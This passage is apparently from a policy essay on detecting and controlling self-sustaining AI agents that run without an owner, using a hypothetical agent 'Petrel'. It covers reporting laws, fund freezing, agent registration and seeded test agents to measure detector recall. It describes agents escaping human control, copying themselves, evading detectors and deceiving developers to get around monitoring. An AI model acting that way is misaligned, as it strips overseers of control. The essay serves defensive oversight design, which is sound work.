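| Web networks such as Cloudflare | None specific to agents | Petrel reads public pages |

The US government has tried to make cloud companies check who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing and for their foreign resellers. They would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report any they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Blank Rome. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance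 Requirements*, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring the signs. The rule would also have covered content delivery networks and proxy services, according to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* by Slack, Duffy and colleagues.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. The rule's duty to report model training would have missed agents like Petrel, which don't train models. Its identity checks might have helped more, since a cloud provider has to identify all its customers to find out which are foreign.

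A newer rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is meant to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule gives data centres a reason to find out where their largest customers are based,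 but an agent that rents one GPU is far below the threshold, and an agent without an owner isn't based in any country.

Developers of the most capable models also have reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The term covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

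Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that amendments have postponed the underlying high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office under a separate article.

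Financial firms have the oldest duties. An American crypto exchange generally has 30 days to report a transaction of $2,000 or more that it suspects involves crime or has no lawful purpose. Under the travel rule, it must pass on the names of the sender and recipient with transfers of at least $3,000. The EU's version has no minimum for crypto transfers. These duties apply to firms that handle customers' money, so they don't cover payments sent directly from a broker's own wallet to Petrel's, whatever the size.

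### A trigger that works before anyone is hurt

Nearly all of these duties are triggered by harm, a suspected crime or a very large amount of computing. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone could hijack an agent without triggering Article 73, which requires harm. A population of solvent agents could grow for a long time without meeting any of these conditions.

Companies could instead report every account that seems to belong to an AI agent, but many couldn't do this reliably. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Such a rule would also produce far too many reports. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, partly because they can be penalised for missing a case but risk very little by reporting an innocent customer. Companies with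 the same incentives would report Inês and thousands of others like her.

Asking the customer might work better. When a company notices an account that runs unattended and seems to cover its own costs, it could write to the account holder and ask for a person to confirm responsibility for the account. If nobody did so within 30 days, the company would file a report. Inês could reply in one line, even after three weeks of illness, and nobody would have to open her patients' letters. Petrel's owner would not reply, so the company would report the account.

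An agent could answer the message, so the company would need evidence that a person replied, such as a personhood credential or a short call. A person could also vouch for an agent they don't really control. Even so, asking would separate most neglected accounts from most supervised ones at little cost. Companies would report only monthly totals for accounts whose owners reply.

### What a report should contain

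Security companies already share details of attacks in a standard format called STIX, which describes things like malicious files and network addresses but was not designed to record who pays an agent's bills. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) finds that no common standard has emerged for evidence about agents' payments, and Bollinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about signs of AI outside human control.

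Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a hijacked agent should include. Their list covers the agent's inputs and memory, the tools it used, how much freedom its designers intended it to have and how much it actually had, and on whose behalf it acted. An investigator needs this much detail to reconstruct one incident. Counting agents would require a much shorter record, and collecting the rest would be intrusive.

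| Field | Entry for Petrel |
|---|---|
| Grade | Probable |
| Evidence | Payments; cloud account |
| Activity began | April 2026 |
| First noticed | December 2026 |
| Unit | One pool of money, one running copy |
| Source of funds | Customers; no top-ups found |
| Last confirmed contact with a person | April 2026 |
| Values for matching | Scrambled wallet address |

The two dates would let the regime's operators calculate its detection lag for every case. Recording only the month is precise enough for this and reveals less than an exact time. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories instead of free text for the same reason, and warn that a rare combination of categories can still identify someone.

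Companies also have to keep the underlying logs long enough. The AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short to investigate a slow attack. It may also be too short for a slow-growing population. If ten agents double every month, there will be 640 by the time the first month's logs expire.

People may also abuse the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident at a competitor so that the resulting report exposes the competitor's secrets. Someone could file false reports to get a rival's account suspended, which is a good reason to require evidence from a second record holder before anyone acts on a report.

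### Joining the records

Like a monitoring body for AI agents, public health agencies have to combine reports from many sources. Doctors and laboratories must by law report certain diseases. Local officials usually receive patients' names, while national agencies work mostly with counts. Many countries also ask a fixed group of clinics, known as sentinel sites, to report every week, which shows the trend without covering every patient. Bollinger and colleagues likewise recommend observing AI systems continuously rather than waiting for incidents. Unlike a virus, someone who runs an agent could read how the detectors work and try to avoid them, so a monitoring body should publish its counts and error rates but show its detailed detection rules only to auditors.

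American industries began setting up information-sharing centres for cybersecurity in 1999. Members exchange signs of attack, such as the network addresses an intruder used, and label each item to show how widely it may be shared. Banks take part because an attacker who hits one of them may hit another the next day. Companies have much less to gain from sharing information about a customer like Petrel, which attacks nobody. A 2015 US law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but the protection is too narrow for a search for self-sustaining agents, which the law doesn't mention. The law also lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it.

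American anti-money-laundering law offers a more useful model. Every two weeks the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, sends a list of suspects to thousands of financial institutions, which have two weeks to search their records and report any matches. A body looking for AI agents could similarly send out scrambled wallet addresses, and institutions would not have to hand over anyone else's records. This system would need a new legal basis, since FinCEN may make these requests only about suspected terrorism and money laundering.

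Bollinger and colleagues would assign monitoring to a federation of groups in several countries, independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry. National AI safety institutes would help the groups get access to data that companies don't publish. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting replication across cloud infrastructure as low for outsiders but high for anyone with regulatory access. The early institutes have no power to compel companies, so a law would have to grant that power.

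A monitoring regime would need independent data because self-reported figures can be badly wrong. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that io.net, a decentralised market for computing, lists 327,000 registered devices, of which between 2,000 and 7,000 are active on a typical day. The registered total includes old registrations and fake devices from an attack in 2024.

### Suspending accounts and freezing money

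Companies can already do most of what it would take to stop an agent that rents its computing. A cloud company can suspend its server, a model provider can revoke its API key, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its coins. But these companies have no agreed standard for when to do this to an agent that has broken no law, and no way to act together.

The issuers of USDC and Tether can freeze funds selectively, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026). The paper's earlier statement that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is compatible with this if it refers to currencies such as ether, which have no issuer. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

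Freezing Petrel's money first would probably be a mistake. Petrel would fail to pay the cloud company its $3 the next morning, and the company might soon delete the server, along with any evidence of copies. It would be better to save the server's contents and the logs, then pause the model account, which would stop Petrel from making decisions and would be easy to reverse. Freezing would be useful if the agent was sending money to new wallets, but it would achieve nothing against an agent that runs on stolen machines and holds no money.

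Marino and Juels also want controls that work earlier. Developers would test whether an agent tends to cause harm with cryptocurrency before giving it access to any. They would also set spending limits and require a second signature for some payments. Exchanges and wallet companies would extend their existing fraud detection to look for signs of agents, and issuers could demand proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint in a phone app, for unusual payments.

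Testing and spending limits depend on the developer's cooperation. Marino and Juels acknowledge that an agent might learn to use a blockchain without anyone giving it access, so they would also test agents that have no wallet. Fraud detection and human approval don't need the developer's help, but they work best against unusual behaviour. Petrel makes the same three small payments every morning, so nothing about them would trigger an anomaly detector.

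### When the detector is wrong

In the earlier example, two independent checks on ten million wallets flagged 810 agents and about 1,000 people and firms. If a reviewer needs four hours for each case, reviewing them all would take about 7,200 hours, or a year's work for four people. A regime without enough reviewers would either leave agents running or cut hundreds of innocent customers off from their accounts.

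Existing rules on notice vary. An American bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, because a criminal might move the money. The same secrecy applied to agents would prevent Inês from correcting the mistake. EU law is more helpful to her. It includes a right to human review of automated decisions, and the Digital Services Act often requires hosting companies to give customers reasons for suspending their accounts. Neither protection provides an independent reviewer who understands AI agents.

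Under a fair procedure, the company would tell the customer about a suspension the same day, unless a judge agreed to a delay, and would preserve the customer's data and money. A reviewer from outside the company would decide within a few days whether the suspension was justified, using the least private evidence available. If the company was wrong, it would restore the account and pay for lost income. Having to pay would also discourage companies from suspending accounts on weak evidence.

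Owners who lose control of an agent also need a reason to report it. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory but remove names from reports and protect those who report from punishment. An owner who could report a runaway agent without ruinous consequences would provide a much faster warning than any detector.

### Identifiers, and the objection that rogues won't register

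Many proposals would attach an identity to each agent so that observers don't have to infer it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) surveys more specific plans. The legal scholar Noam Kolt discusses identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an activity and others that resemble company registration. Kevin Werbach proposes two tiers of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and would give the deployer legal protections in return.

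Gong recommends that businesses carry out "Know Your Agent" checks to establish who operates an agent, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, what evidence links its actions to instructions, and who can stop it. The distinction between ability and permission is useful because an agent may be able to rent servers without being allowed to.

Little of this is required by law. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's register covers certain high-risk systems and probably leaves out most agents. *AI Identity* (2026) found no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent. Signing an agent's website visits with Web Bot Auth is voluntary.

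Criminals wouldn't register their agents, and an escaped agent wouldn't register itself, but registration by law-abiding owners could still narrow the search. Suppose 4 million ordinary agents are active, along with 1,000 that nobody controls, or 4,000 ordinary agents for each uncontrolled one. If owners registered 95% of the ordinary agents, and none of the 1,000 appeared in the register, an investigator would have to check about 200 unregistered agents, on average, to find an uncontrolled one.

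This reply is sound only if the register is reliable. The ERC-8004 registries accept empty entries, so their totals couldn't support this calculation. A rogue agent could also use a registered agent's identifier unless other companies could verify it, for example with a signature. The investigator must first recognise an agent, which remains difficult. The 200,000 ordinary agents left outside the register would come under more suspicion than before, and most of them would belong to hobbyists and people who had never heard of it.

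A simple register would not show that an agent like Petrel had been abandoned, because its owner could have registered it in the spring and then vanished. Requiring a person to renew each entry every six months would fix this. When Petrel's entry expired, the model provider and the cloud company could ask who was responsible for it, so the register would help to find abandoned agents.

### Releasing agents on purpose

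Nobody can measure a detector's recall without knowing how many agents there are to find. A monitoring body could run a known number of harmless test agents and count how many the detector finds, much as some airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. Nobody appears to have published such a test with self-sustaining agents in real markets.

A trustee outside the monitoring body would keep a sealed list of the test agents, their wallets and their accounts. Senior staff at the companies involved would consent in advance, but the analysts would not know how many agents there were or when they would start. Each agent would do useful, routine work, such as selling weather summaries to buyers recruited for the test. It would have a spending limit, an off switch and a fixed end date, and it could copy itself only a set number of times, onto machines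 the sponsor had rented. Based on Petrel's costs, running 40 agents for three months would cost about $63,000, plus staff costs.

Suppose the trustee releases 40 agents and the analysts find 26 of them within three months, a median of 19 days after release. Recall is 26/40, or 65%. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 50% to 78%.

The median lag of 19 days understates how long detection took, because it covers only the 26 agents that the analysts found. By day 19 they had found about 13, a third of those released. In that time, a population that doubles every month would grow by about 55%, and one that doubles every five days would grow fourteenfold. By comparison, public health agencies increasingly aim to detect an outbreak within seven days and report it within one more day.

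Investigators can also use the result to correct a count of real agents for those they missed. If they confirmed 130 real agents in the same three months, the best estimate of the total would be 130/0.65, or 200. Based on the range for recall alone, the total would be between about 170 and 260. These estimates assume that real agents are as easy to find as the test agents. The table shows how the estimate could change if recall depended on how the agents operate.

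| How the agent operates | Test agents released | Test agents found | Recall | Real agents found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, pays in USDC | 16 | 14 | 88% | 40 | 46 |
| Commercial model, pays by card | 12 | 8 | 67% | 40 | 60 |
| Open-weight model on a rented GPU | 12 | 4 | 33% | 50 | 150 |
| All | 40 | 26 | 65% | 130 | 256 |

The estimate rises from 200 to 256 because more of the real agents belong to the group that analysts usually miss. The figure for that group rests on four detections, so a serious test would need several hundred agents. Even then, recall would probably be no higher for agents whose owners try to hide them than for test agents. Testers could ethically imitate agents on stolen machines only in a closed network or on machines lent by volunteers.

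False alarms need a different test, and checking a random sample of the alarms raised in practice would be more informative than adding volunteers who run small automated businesses like Inês's. If the trustee added 40 such volunteers and the analysts flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. In the earlier example, even a 1% rate produced so many false alarms that the agents were hard to find among them.

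### A small start or a full regime

| | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | About ten volunteers, including clouds, model providers, a stablecoin issuer and a web network | All sizeable companies of these kinds, by law |
| Reports | Monthly totals under shared definitions | Totals, plus individual cases when no person answers |
| Joining body | A small team at a nonprofit or AI safety institute | A public body that can query companies' records |
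| Powers | Companies' existing terms of service | Suspension and freezing under a legal standard |
| Appeal | Each company's own process, with published error rates | An independent reviewer, with compensation |
| Registration | Voluntary | Verified, with regular renewal |
| Tests | 40 agents twice a year | Several hundred agents across countries and types |

The minimum version would work like a group of sentinel clinics, showing a trend among the participating companies but little about activity elsewhere. If eight staff cost $200,000 each and the body ran two tests a year, it would cost less than $2 million annually. Foundations or governments could pay for it, and the companies would contribute staff time. No new law should be necessary as long as the companies share only totals with enough noise added.

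Membership fees could also provide money. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for a register of AI systems that do scientific work, would use them to fund a nonprofit. The nonprofit would also settle disputes over identifiers, and its board would include publishers, universities and AI developers so that no single group controlled it. Fees make a body less dependent on grants, but a monitoring body that relied on fees from cloud companies and model providers might hesitate to publish a figure that embarrassed them. Bollinger and colleagues want money from outside the industry for this reason.

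The full version would shift much of the cost to companies, and small ones would pay more per customer. Suppose a cloud company with two million customers hires 100 people at $100,000 a year each to handle checks and reports. That comes to $5 per customer a year. A GPU company with 2,000 customers that hires one such person pays $50 per customer. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), an industry group's response to the Commerce Department's proposal, states that most of the group's members are small or medium-sized businesses. Exempting such businesses would save money, but agents that can't pass identity checks would be most likely to use the exempt sellers. A government could instead pay for a shared checking service, so that small companies wouldn't need their own compliance departments.

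People like Inês would lose days of income and spend hours proving that they run their own businesses, and no company's budget would account for these losses. The minimum version would cause almost none of this harm because it reports no individual accounts. Two or three rounds of tests would also show whether the detectors were good enough to justify the full version. If analysts found only a quarter of the test agents and most of their alarms were false, giving them the power to suspend accounts would harm many customers and stop few agents.
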